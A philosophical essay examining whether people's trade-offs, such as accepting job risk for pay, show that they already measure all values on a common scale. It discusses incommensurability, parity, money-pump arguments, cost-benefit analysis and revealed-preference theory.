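# Do People's Choices Show That They Already Measure Their Values on One Scale?

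## The argument from choice to a common scale

A worker who leaves a safe job for a more dangerous one because it pays better gives up some safety for money. Suppose the new job pays $1,000 a year more and adds 1 in 10,000 to her yearly chance of dying at work. An observer can divide the money by the risk and calculate that she accepted $10 for each added one-in-a-million chance of death, though she may never have thought of any such number. Economists scale such figures up to a "value of a statistical life," which here is $10 million.

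The argument from choice generalizes from cases like hers. People often say that money cannot measure life or friendship, yet they trade such things against money. Proponents conclude that people must already weigh them on one scale. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have all taken sides in this debate, usually under the heading "incommensurability". The word comes from Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side. Aristotle later applied it to values that lack a common unit. He denied that money could measure the worth of everything, as the philosopher Ruth Chang recounts in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), but he also hinted that an agreed currency might do well enough for practical purposes.

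### The argument in steps

The law professor Brian Bix, in *Dealing with Incommensurability for Dessert and Desert* (1998), reports the argument as economists and rational choice theorists make it. Besides the risky job he gives a homelier case. Someone breaks a lunch date with a friend to pursue a lucrative opportunity, but would not have broken it for a far less lucrative one. On the economists' account, that person has begun to put a dollar value on the friendship. Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

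1. People choose between options that offer different goods, such as more pay or more safety.
2. Their choices depend on the amounts. The worker who refuses the dangerous job for an extra $100 takes it for an extra $1,000.
3. Someone who takes one option when another was available prefers the option she took. (Economists call a preference that they attribute on such evidence a revealed preference.)
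4. Where choices switch as the amounts change, there is a point at which one good exactly makes up for the other.
5. Someone for whom every good has such a point against every other weighs them all on one scale.

Therefore people already weigh different goods on one scale.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third has drawn the most criticism from lawyers. Bix cites Cass Sunstein as a critic of the whole idea of revealed preference, and Sunstein's *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) argues that no single metric can be used to assess human goods. Epstein (1995) takes the other side in *Are Values Incommensurable, or Is Utility the Ruler of the World?*, defining utility as what people want when they choose among the alternatives open to them, in both commerce and social life. That definition makes the third premise very easy to accept, but if "utility" means whatever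 a person wanted when she chose, then saying that she chose by utility doesn't tell us how she arrived at the choice, including whether she used a scale.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Writers use the argument to support at least three claims, and often slide from one to another:

- **(a)** An exchange rate describes the person's choices.
- **(b)** The person ranks the options: she holds one of them better, or holds them equally good.
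- **(c)** The person measures the goods in one common unit, so that the gap between two options has a size.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses a hospital administrator who can pay for a five-year-old's liver transplant or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Yudkowsky argues that if nobody could save more lives by rearranging a limited budget, the spending "must be consistent with a particular dollar value on human life". (The quoted words appear in *A humane solution was never intended*, an essay that attacks his treatment of the case.) Because he says only "consistent with", he is making claim (a). He does not attribute a ranking or a unit of measurement to the administrator here, and his conclusion applies only to budgets that already meet this demanding condition.

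An observer can calculate an exchange rate from a choice that involved no ranking. Suppose the worker thinks hard about the two jobs, cannot say which is better for her, and takes the dangerous one because it is closer to home. The observer's division still gives $10 per one-in-a-million risk. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject gives a similar example, in which the judge of a piano competition cannot compare two finalists for musical talent. The judge must still award the prize, and may choose a finalist for delightful phrasing, or to please the sponsor, who is one finalist's uncle. Chang warns against concluding from the award that the two were comparable in talent.

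A long series of choices is better evidence of a person's ranking than a single choice, as a defender of the argument will answer, but the choices can be consistent even if she has not ranked the options. Suppose the worker's union publishes a tariff of $10 for each one-in-a-million risk, and she accepts every posting that meets the tariff and refuses every posting that falls short. A single rate now fits her whole career, yet she may still have no view on whether a given dangerous posting is better for her than the safe one. Perhaps she ranks following the tariff above ignoring it, but she can rank those policies without ranking the jobs.

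People can also rank options without measuring them. A worker might always take the safest job on offer and look at pay only to break ties. She can rank any two jobs, but no amount of money makes up for any added risk, so she has no rate for converting one into the other. Ordinary rankings also lack a unit, because they record only order. If she ranks three jobs, an observer could label them 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1, since the distances between the labels mean nothing. Distances on a thermometer do have meaning, such as the 180 degrees Fahrenheit between the freezing and boiling points of water. As Chang puts it, one alternative can be morally better than another without being better "by 2.34 units".

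The economist Edward Morey disagrees. He holds that to rank the courses a life might take, a person must be able to reduce every kind of betterment to one dimension, and he adds that many people deny that they can. He is right in one sense, because a complete ranking puts everything in a single order. But claim (c) requires a measure of how much better one course is than another, and a ranking doesn't provide that, just as lining people up by height doesn't show how much taller one person is than the next.

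People often cite regret as evidence against a common unit. Bix's example is a parent who works longer hours for the family's security, thinks the choice was right, and still regrets the lost time at home. If both goods were amounts of one thing, it seems that choosing the larger amount would leave nothing to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports James Griffin's reply that people in such cases often feel only that the lost good was irreplaceable. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may take two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. So although regret is decent evidence that goods differ in kind, it is poor evidence that a person cannot rank them.

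The gap between ranking and measuring matters to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money. According to Chang in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, this method is at best a crude heuristic if values lack a common unit. The gap also matters to machines that learn from human choices. Giving each outcome a single score presupposes the scale that is in dispute, and *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* warns that this may be a serious obstacle to aligning powerful AI with human values.

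### Commensurable, comparable, incomparable

Values are *commensurable* when one unit can express amounts of all of them. Two options are *comparable* for a stated purpose when one is better than the other or they are equally good, and *incomparable* otherwise.

Comparing two things requires a stated purpose. Nobody can say whether an apple or an orange is better without knowing what it is for, but the orange is better for preventing scurvy. When people call two things "apples and oranges", they have often just not stated the purpose. The difficulty of a comparison can also depend on the purpose, since two jobs may be easy to compare for income and very hard to compare for the kind of life they would make possible.

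The use of "incommensurable" varies a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in June 2025, uses it for two options when neither is better and they aren't equally good, while Chang uses it for the lack of a common unit.

If a common unit measures two options, they are comparable, because one has more units than the other or they have the same number. One convincing case of incomparable options would therefore show that no common unit measures both, and philosophers have put much effort into finding such a case. But options can be comparable without a common unit. In Chang's example of a choice between a new car and a gift to the charity Oxfam, the gift may be morally better even if no unit measures both.

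### The small-improvement test

Their best-known candidate comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or a successful career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better than the other. The obvious explanation is that the two are equally good. To check it, improve one of them slightly. In Chang's version the clarinettist's salary goes up by ten dollars. If the careers had been exactly equal, the ten dollars would tip the balance and make the improved musical career better than the legal one. Most people who consider the case find that it does no such thing. In general form:

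1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

Leo Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance* (1998), gives the example of a car buyer who can't decide between a Toyota and a Honda. The buyer looks indifferent, yet has no trouble choosing between two identical Hondas when one costs a few dollars less. If the buyer were truly indifferent between the Toyota and the Honda, a small discount on either one should settle that choice just as easily.

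Raz's case concerns how good the careers are. A similar argument about what people prefer is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The version about preferences threatens the argument from choice more directly, because it bears on the fourth premise. The worker refuses the dangerous job at $100 extra and takes it at $1,000. According to the premise, the two jobs balance at one exact sum in between. But she may be unable to rank them at $400, $410 or even $600. In that case there is a range of sums at which she cannot rank the jobs, instead of the single balancing sum the premise requires, and an observer who sees only her final choice cannot tell which of these is true of her.

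Philosophers read the lawyer and the clarinettist in four ways:

- **Incomparability** (Raz): neither career is better and they are not equal, and there is nothing more to say about how they stand.
- **Vagueness** (John Broome): "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it is neither true nor false that one career is better.
- **Ignorance** (Donald Regan): one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and people cannot tell which.
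- **Parity** (Chang): the careers stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

Options on a par are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal, so they are incomparable in the sense defined above. Chang, however, counts them as comparable in a way that she thinks other writers have overlooked. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they hardly seem equal. But Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad painter, and one can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, leading from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step could turn a pair that people can compare into one that they cannot. Critics reply that arguments from small steps mislead when they use vague words, since a similar argument would prove that a man who loses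 all his hair one strand at a time never goes bald.

Regan objects to the test's first step. He observes that the cases that pass it are always hard, and argues that someone who finds a case hard is entitled to say "I don't know which is better" but not "neither is better". Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, taken advice from across the country and concluded, with some confidence, that neither is more talented. Such a committee seems to have evidence for its verdict, and not just to be uncertain. Regan can still say that the committee is wrong, but he then has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so often.

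The vagueness reading has the advantage of needing few new assumptions, because everybody already accepts that words have borderline cases. Broome's own argument for it is weaker. It depends on the principle that even a slight asymmetry between two options makes one of them better. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several published counterexamples to this principle, and Chang adds that it is plausible only for qualities that come in units, like weight. If she is right, Broome's argument against incomparability assumes the common unit whose existence is in question.

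These disagreements matter less to the argument from choice than one might expect. If the jobs are incomparable or on a par over some range of pay, no sum in that range exactly makes up for the risk. If the comparison is vague, it is not true of any particular sum that it exactly makes up for the risk. There is an exact point of balance only if the worker is simply ignorant of it. In that case, either the jobs have an order she has not discovered, or she has a ranking of her own that she cannot consult. An undiscovered order would be a fact about the jobs and would not show that she has weighed anything. A ranking of her own would rescue the argument, but showing that she has one takes more evidence than her choice of job.

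## Whether choosing for a reason requires a ranking

A worker who takes the dangerous job because it is closer to home has not shown that she ranks the two jobs. But most people can say more about why they took a job, and would defend the choice if a friend questioned it. So a defender of the argument from choice can still make the narrower claim that someone who chooses for good reasons must have ranked the options, since a good reason for taking one job has to be a reason for taking it instead of the other. Philosophers have argued about this claim since the 1980s.

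### Comparativism

Ruth Chang defends what she calls comparativism, the view closest to the claim that choosing for a reason requires a ranking. On this view, a choice is justified only if the options compare in some way for the purpose at hand, and that comparison gives the chooser's reasons their force. For example, the fact that going out to dinner will be fun seems a complete reason for going, even though it mentions no alternative. But it no longer justifies going if dinner will be only mildly amusing and staying home to grade papers would be much more fun. Chang concludes that the reason depended all along on an unstated comparison. Similarly, in logic, someone who infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q" does not list the rule of inference among the premises, yet the premises support the conclusion only because of the rule. Chang treats duties the same way. A promise to attend a friend's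 wedding cannot justify going if one also promised to attend an uncle's funeral and doing that would better fulfil the duty to keep promises.

Even if comparativism is true, it gives the argument from choice only limited support. It concerns what makes a choice justified, which the chooser may never have thought about, just as people can reason validly without having heard of rules of inference. It also doesn't support the idea of a common unit, because Chang insists that options can be compared without one. And she counts options as comparable when they are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. By her standard, a person can therefore be fully justified in choosing either of two careers that are on a par.

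Donald Regan holds that of any two options, one is better or they are exactly equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers defend the same conclusion from language. They argue that for any comparative, such as "taller", "kinder" or "better", logic requires that x is at least as tall, kind or good as y, or that y is at least as tall, kind or good as x. Chang replies that value might be lumpy, so that a small improvement sometimes fails to make a thing better than its rival. If lumpy value is conceivable, Regan cannot rule out the hard cases by definition and has to argue that people misjudge them.

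### Options that reason leaves open

The dinner example shows that fun fails to justify going out when staying home would be better, but it leaves open whether fun is enough when staying home would not be better.

The economist Amartya Sen built a theory of choice on this difference. An *optimiser* chooses an option that is at least as good as every alternative. A *maximiser*, in Sen's sense, chooses an option that is not worse than any alternative. If all the options are comparable, the two rules permit the same choices. If a legal career and a musical career are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so an optimiser can choose neither, while a maximiser can choose either.

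Joseph Raz gives a similar account of the chooser. Her reasons rule out some careers, perhaps because she would be miserable in them or could not earn a living, and leave others eligible. Her will then settles which eligible career she takes up. By "will" Raz means only the ability to choose and to act intentionally, and using it involves no further reasoning. Whether she becomes a clarinettist or a lawyer, she acts for the reasons that favour that career. Raz's chooser does rank many pairs of options, since she has to compare careers to decide which are eligible. An observer who followed her for years would find considerable order in her choices and might easily suppose that she ranked every pair.

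Chang first answers that eligibility is itself a comparison, because two eligible careers are equally acceptable to reason. That may be true, but two students who both passed an exam are also equal in having passed, and this doesn't show which of them knows more. In a later chapter, she answers that people find Sen's rule attractive because they think of cases such as the law. No statute covers how often to brush one's teeth, so brushing twice a day and brushing three times a day are both legal by default. She argues that practical reason has no such gaps, because it covers every intentional action. This diagnosis fits the two careers badly, because the woman choosing between them has strong reasons for each, whereas the law provides no reasons for or against either way of brushing. Raz and Sen have the stronger argument on this point.

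### A series of swaps

A more practical objection is that people who follow Raz or Sen can end up worse off through a series of trades. Defenders of complete preferences need an objection like this because their usual argument is weak. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that economists have often justified the assumption that people rank everything by pointing out that people do make choices. It also lists several theorists, including Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann, who denied that rationality requires a complete ranking. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "the agent has to choose something" a bad argument, since a person can choose arbitrarily between options that she does not rank.

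Chang illustrates the danger with hot drinks. Suppose you cannot rank tea and coffee for taste, and you still cannot when the tea cools slightly.

1. You hold a cup of hot, fresh tea. Someone offers you coffee for it. The coffee is not worse than the tea, so Sen's rule permits the swap, and you make it.
2. The same person offers you a cup of cooler, staler tea for the coffee. You cannot rank these either, so the rule permits this swap too.
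3. You now hold the cooler tea. You began with hot tea, which you definitely prefer.

Chang says that such trades, repeated often enough and across enough goods, would leave a person with a life barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example involving money. A musician moves to a slightly inferior legal career, then to a slightly inferior musical one, and then pays a small sum to get her original musical career back. She now has the career she started with but less money, and she can repeat the cycle. Each move seemed reasonable when she made it, and philosophers disagree about which one was the mistake.

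Nien-hê Hsieh offers an answer for careers. Someone who constantly switches careers barely has one. Success in law or music takes commitment, and someone who has taken up music comes to care about the things that favour it, so a legal career attracts her less than it did. This argument is convincing for careers and marriages but doesn't apply to tea, which requires no commitment.

John Broome's reply covers both cases. He suggests that someone who chooses law over music has thereby chosen law over any less successful career in music, so she has already decided against a worse musical career when one comes along. She can change her mind without being irrational, even if she ends up worse off than she could have been, provided that she disowns her earlier choice. Broome finds her puzzling only if she endorses both choices at the same time. Chang's own later solution gives the will a larger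 role. When two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one, and the commitment creates a new reason to stay with it.

The most careful recent version of the objection comes from Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He reduces the series to two choices that a person knows about in advance. She can keep A, or she can go on to a choice between B and a slightly worsened A, written A−. She prefers A to A−, and she cannot rank B against either. Gustafsson grants that nothing forces her to finish with A−, because she may always stop at B, and so an exploiter could not count on her money. He still thinks that she goes wrong, and he argues as follows:

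1. Ending up with A− after turning down A, with full knowledge of the offers, is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices was irrational.
3. The final choice was not. By then A was gone, and she did not prefer B to A−. Letting the loss of A count against A− would be like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.
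4. So the mistake was giving up A in the first place.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person happens to do later. So giving up A was irrational even if she then stopped at B.

Gustafsson uses this result in a longer argument that rational people have complete preferences. But the fifth step has a strange consequence for a musician who knows that, if she becomes a lawyer, she will later hear of a slightly worse post in music. On Gustafsson's account, she is not permitted to become a lawyer, even if she is certain to turn the post down and would practise law contentedly for forty years. He admits that his conclusion may seem puzzling when a person is certain what she will choose.

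*There are no coherence theorems* rejects the third step instead. It recommends never taking anything worse than an option you have already turned down. A tea drinker who follows this policy may swap her hot tea for coffee but will then refuse the cooler tea. The policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as she knows which offers are coming, can foresee her own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences (if she prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third). She gives up an option only if she could later get something that is not worse, and she can then take it. Gustafsson would object that she is letting a lost option influence her. But she uses the past only to settle a matter that her preferences leave open, unlike the person who finishes a bad meal, who does something she would rather not do. That seems harmless,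 and much easier to accept than a ban on becoming a lawyer.

Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument shows only that people *ought* to rank their options. The argument from choice requires that people *do* rank them, and plenty of people have preferences they ought not to have. Observing that few people lose their savings through swaps of this kind would not show that people rank their options, because they could avoid such losses by ranking everything, by following the policy just described, or by never being offered such swaps.

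### Deciding by what one owes

Raz's chooser has reasons for each option but cannot say which is better overall. Elizabeth Anderson describes people who do not ask which is better overall. Suppose that the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. According to Anderson, in ordinary moral thinking you would ask what you owe your mother and what you owe your friend, not whether your mother's life is worth more than the friendship. Similarly, the sociologist Steven Lukes says that a monk regards celibacy as a sacrifice required by his calling and does not justify it by comparing two ways of life.

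Anderson supports this with a pragmatist theory of value. To call something good, she says, is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, where valuing includes such attitudes as love, respect and awe. Nothing further about the thing makes the claim true. She treats comparisons in the same way. If comparing the overall worth of two goods would serve no practical purpose, the comparison is neither true nor false, and the goods are incomparable. She describes three situations in which people have no good reason to compare:

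- The comparison would be pointless or boring, as in a guide to the ten billion greatest artworks of all time.
- A person does well to leave room for whims and moods, for instance in deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon.
- The goods play such different parts in deliberation that comparing them head to head makes no sense, as with the mother and the friend.

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, answers each of these. Comparisons that seem silly in the abstract can matter to somebody, such as the judge of a youth art contest who has to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. Someone who is free to choose a dessert on a whim may still have good reason to compare the chocolate cake and the passion fruit mousse for nutrition, and cases in which whim is enough are not the ones that matter most to a theory of reasoned choice.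 On the mother and the friend, Chang replies that people can compare two goods without putting them on a common scale or trying to get as much value as possible, though Anderson assumes they must do both. A person can judge a friendship better than a stick of gum with no unit that measures both, and without thinking that she ought to have as many friends as she can.

These are good objections to the claim that the two goods are incomparable, but Anderson's account of how the daughter decides can still be right. Chang shows that the daughter could compare her mother's life with the friendship, but not that she did. Chang might add that the daughter must at least compare her obligations to see which is stronger. Even so, the strength of an obligation can vary independently of the worth of a good. If the mother had made her daughter promise never to sacrifice the friendship to save her, the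 daughter might owe her something different, although the mother's life would be worth as much as before. An observer who calculated an exchange rate between lives and friendships from such decisions would be measuring the strength of obligations, not the worth of the goods.

### Refusing to sell a friend

Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars to end your friendship with a close friend, Eve. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz, who uses the example of a large sum for leaving one's spouse for a month, thinks this reaction is part of what friendship and marriage are. Social convention requires friends to react this way, much as it requires them to listen when Eve is depressed.

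Raz then asks what a friend must believe to react like that. She cannot believe that the money is worth as much as the friendship, or more. Nor, he argues, can she believe that the friendship is worth more, since she would then be glad to *buy* a friend at a low price, and people are not. That leaves the belief that friendship and money are incomparable. Raz concludes that only people who believe this can have friends. He thinks the others have chosen a life that lacks one kind of good, but not that they have made a mistake.

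Yet people regularly take better-paid jobs far from their friends and families, and nobody concludes that they all lack friends. Raz foresaw this objection. Companionship, he writes, is "one ingredient in a complex pattern of life including work", and people may strike their own balance among the ingredients. Taking cash for not seeing someone expresses contempt for the relationship, while moving away for a job usually does not. Chang gives parallel cases. Most people would refuse a lump sum to let someone expose them to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for work that exposes them to one. If that is right, the worker in the dangerous job may have no general price for safety. She accepted $10 for each one-in-a-million risk as part of a job, but might be outraged if a stranger offered her the same money for the same risk outside a job.

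The distant job is still a problem for Raz, because the amount of money matters. A father may turn down a post in another city at 5 percent more pay and accept it at double. If companionship and money were incomparable at every amount, it would be hard to see why doubling the pay should make a difference. Raz can sensibly reply that a small raise is too trivial to make the move eligible, and that over a wide range of higher salaries both staying and going are open to the father. But he then has to give up the claim that money and companionship never compare. He can claim only that there is a range of salaries within which the father does not rank the options, though he does rank them outside it.

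Chang also attacks the inference itself. If friendship cannot be compared with money, then money cannot be compared with friendship either, so believing them incomparable is an odd way to express a high regard for friendship. Someone who judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar is surely still Eve's friend. People's reluctance to buy friends also proves little, because money cannot buy the shared history that friendship needs. Chang thinks that if a lonely rich man could give God his yacht in exchange for a past with a friend in it, he ought to accept.

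Chang proposes that a close friendship is "emphatically better" than a million dollars, and that adding more dollars would not change this. Her claim applies only to particular friendships. She would rather have the million than a slightly awkward friendship of sorts with the local butcher, kept up by small talk. Her account lets a person rank a close friendship above money, but it allows no exchange rate between them, since no sum makes up for losing the friend. So the strongest case against Raz does not support a common scale.

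Raz concedes that a ranking could describe how friends behave. A friend might rank avoiding any trade of friendship for money highest, having the friendship second and having the money third. She would then refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one. Raz denies that people actually value these things this way, and their behaviour alone cannot show whether he is right.

### Courts, regulators and cost-benefit analysis

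Unlike the clarinettist choosing her career, a government usually owes people an explanation of its choices. In *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart suggested that choosing one policy over another may be justified if it contributes more to the common good, but observed that there seems to be no scale for measuring contributions of different kinds. Boot (2017), in *Problems of Incommensurability*, takes up this worry with an example from medicine. A disease has a serious form and a milder form, each affecting 500 patients, and the budget covers only 500 treatments. Treatment gives a patient with the serious form one extra QALY (a year of life in full health, or the equivalent) and a patient with the milder form two. Treating the patients with the serious form, who are in greater need, therefore gains 500 QALYs, while treating those with the milder form, who benefit more, gains 1,000.

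Sen has written that such conflicts may pose no problem if the weights we give to different values are clear enough. Boot replies that the weights are not clear in these cases. He argues that when neither value is definitely more important and both differences are significant, reasoning cannot determine their weights, and any decision remains incompletely justified. This seems right about public decisions, and it exposes a limit in Raz's theory. A patient the hospital turns away will not be satisfied to hear that both policies were eligible and that the officials exercised their will. But Boot's conclusion also counts against the argument from choice, because the officials will choose a policy whether or not they have a weight for need against benefit.

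In American law the dispute has centred on cost-benefit analysis. Cass Sunstein argues that no monetary scale can precisely measure pristine beaches, loving relationships or civil rights, and that the method is therefore unsuitable for them. His reason, which resembles Anderson's, is that people lose something by putting two things on one scale when they properly value them in different ways. In 1997 Chang thought that the method could probably work without a precise unit, as long as costs and benefits were comparable. In the later chapter she concludes that without such a unit it is only a crude heuristic. Her later view is better, because an agency that subtracts $40 million of costs from $50 million of benefits treats the difference as a real quantity, which a ranking of policies alone would not justify.

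Matthew Adler, a law professor who has surveyed the forms of cost-benefit analysis, is more favourable to it. He and Eric Posner have defended it as a rough procedure for agencies to track people's overall well-being, not as the standard that makes a policy right. This kind of defence does not assume that citizens already have a common scale in their heads. The agency adopts a scale because it has to decide many cases consistently, and critics can then ask whether the scale is a good one.

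Judges can do something similar. *Comparison Excluding Commitments* argues that the lack of a measure is a fairly minor problem in court, because judges are well placed to construct one. But some litigants have commitments that forbid the comparison even where a scale exists, and the article holds that courts should sometimes respect those commitments. A friend who *could* put a price on Eve but is committed to not doing so would be in this position. Raz wrote about a belief, but he may have been describing this kind of commitment.

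### A calm choice without a verdict

Suppose a woman spends a year deciding between careers in law and music, becomes a clarinetist, and is at ease with her choice. When friends ask which career was better, she says she couldn't tell them.

Regan has to attribute the woman's answer to ignorance. On that view, she is calm because she has made a large bet and sees no use in worrying. Chang can say that the careers were on a par and that the woman gave herself a reason to stay with music by committing to it. If the careers were truly incomparable, though, Chang must say that the woman merely "plumped" for one. Chang distinguishes this from picking between equals, which is arbitrary but permitted by reason, whereas plumping is outside reason's scope. She likens plumping to a starving animal reaching for the nearest food, or to the radically free choice that Jean-Paul Sartre described. The woman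 may instead have changed the question, just as someone who cannot tell whether she would enjoy a Hitchcock thriller more than Bach played on wine glasses may decide to go for novelty. The woman may well protest that she did none of this, since she had reasons for choosing music and can list them.

Sen and Raz can accept her description. She had good reasons for music, law was not better, and she chose music. They still have to explain why she will not switch to a slightly worse legal career and then back to a musical career slightly worse than the one she chose, but they can use Broome's answer that she has already decided. Someone who believes in a common scale has the hardest task, because he must say that she had a measure of both careers even though it did not enable her to tell which was better. He cannot cite her choice as evidence, since all the others also expected her to choose.

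More information might help to distinguish these views. If Regan is right, a woman who knew everything about both lives could name the better one or find them exactly equal, whereas on Raz's view she could still have to choose.

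## What choice data can and cannot establish

One choice between two careers is weak evidence of a ranking, so a defender of the argument from choice may want more data. Economists can often follow the same household through hundreds of purchases as prices change, and they have worked out exactly which buying patterns are consistent with a person ranking everything.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

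In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers by what they buy rather than by their feelings of satisfaction, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson required only that she never also reveal the opposite preference between the same two baskets. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

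A shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 oranges in a week when apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges. In each week the other basket would have cost only $8. If she prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

Inconsistency can also run through a longer circle, in which she reveals a preference for a first basket over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such circles in 1950, but he and Samuelson both assumed that the economist knows what a consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat dropped this assumption in 1967. His theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, applies to any finite list of purchases. The list fits some utility function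 that rises with the amount of every good exactly when it contains no cycle of the following kind: the shopper bought each basket when she could have afforded the next one in the circle, and at least once the next one was strictly cheaper. (A utility function is a rule that gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the shopper prefers.)

The condition that more is better is essential because, without it, a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases. A shopper who is indifferent between all baskets may buy any of them.

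The proof also tells an analyst how to build the function. For each purchase *t* she looks for a number u(t) and a positive multiplier λ(t) such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*:

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket *s* − cost of basket *t*, both at the prices of purchase *t*)

If basket *s* was cheaper at those prices, the bracket is negative and basket *s* must get the lower number. A computer can find suitable numbers quickly whenever they exist, and they exist exactly when the list has no forbidden cycle. To score a basket that the shopper never bought, the analyst substitutes it for basket *s* on the right-hand side, calculates the result for each recorded purchase, and takes the smallest. Usually many different sets of numbers work. The analyst calculates all the utilities, since the shopper supplies only the purchases.

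### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that the choices are consistent, which is informative because people's choices often aren't. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which each person repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at changing prices. Only 20 of the 154 people avoided every forbidden cycle, but most of the others came close. Near-fit is usually measured by the largest share of each budget that an analyst can keep while removing all the violations. At least two thirds of the people scored above 0.9, so shrinking their budgets by a tenth would have made their choices consistent.

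Some records could hardly fail the test. If a household grows richer so fast that it can always afford its earlier baskets but never its later ones, its choices cannot form a cycle, whatever it buys.

Consistent choices can also come from procedures that involve no weighing. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine an employer who receives the files of candidates A and B in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer might conclude that he prefers A. They also discuss Herbert Simon's "satisficer", who goes through a list and takes the first option that is good enough. If an observer collects everything a satisficer would take from a set of options as the order varies, the results obey the weak axiom. Yet the satisficer only sorts options into two grades and doesn't measure how good any of them is.

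An even simpler example is a machine that looks up its answer in a table. Schipper (2009) points out in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that for any person choosing from finitely many options, such a machine could make the same choices by storing the person's choice from each menu. If the person's choices are consistent, so are the machine's, even though it never compares the options.

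### Utility numbers and exchange rates

Even if the shopper ranks every basket, the numbers in her utility function are only *ordinal*, like the labels an observer might put on three ranked jobs. Cubing them all would not change her choices.

To get *cardinal* utilities, where the size of the gaps between numbers is meaningful, economists usually use gambles. They might assign 0 to the worst of three jobs and 100 to the best, then consider a gamble that gives a person either the best job or the worst. They look for the chance of the best job that makes the gamble exactly as good, to her, as having the middle job for certain. If that chance is 70 percent, the middle job gets 70. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works if the person's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, one of which is that she ranks every pair. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences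 as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes them asking the reader to accept "for the moment" a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". A cardinal scale built this way therefore cannot be evidence that people rank everything, because the method assumes that they do. The numbers also depend on how the person feels about risk. Someone who hates gambling may give the middle job 90 simply because it is certain.

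An exchange rate doesn't require a cardinal scale. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes a consumer who is indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. For her, 3 extra oranges make up for losing 2 apples, even if the analyst cubes all her utilities. But this rate holds only between those two baskets, and she might want many more oranges for her last apple. The rate also depends on her being indifferent between the baskets, not merely unable to rank them.

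Someone can also rank all the options without having an exchange rate. A worker who gives safety strict priority, and looks at pay only to break ties, has none, because she is never indifferent between two jobs that differ in risk. If safety and pay can both vary continuously, no utility function can even represent her ranking. Such a function would have to give each level of safety its own stretch of the number line, running from the worst-paid job at that level to the best-paid, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would then contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But fractions can be listed one by one and the points on a continuous scale of safety cannot, so there are too few fractions for every level of safety to have its own.

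Afriat's theorem implies that no finite list of purchases could show that a person gives one good strict priority over another. Suppose a charity gives vaccines strict priority over toys and spends every budget entirely on vaccines. If a dose has never cost more than 50 times as much as a toy, a utility function that counts one dose as worth 51 toys would lead to the same purchases. An economist who fitted that function would report that the charity values a dose at 51 toys, even though no number of toys would make up for one dose.

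### The "as if" defence

Many economists would accept all this and see no problem, because they never meant utility to describe anyone's mind. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles. A government that wants to know how many more drivers will buy a safer car if the price falls by $500 needs a function that predicts purchases, whether or not drivers use one to decide.

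Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took this position furthest in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). According to Schipper, they hold that "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing in standard economics. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) divide Gul and Pesendorfer's position into three claims: that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should describe choices, ideally as the maximising of something.

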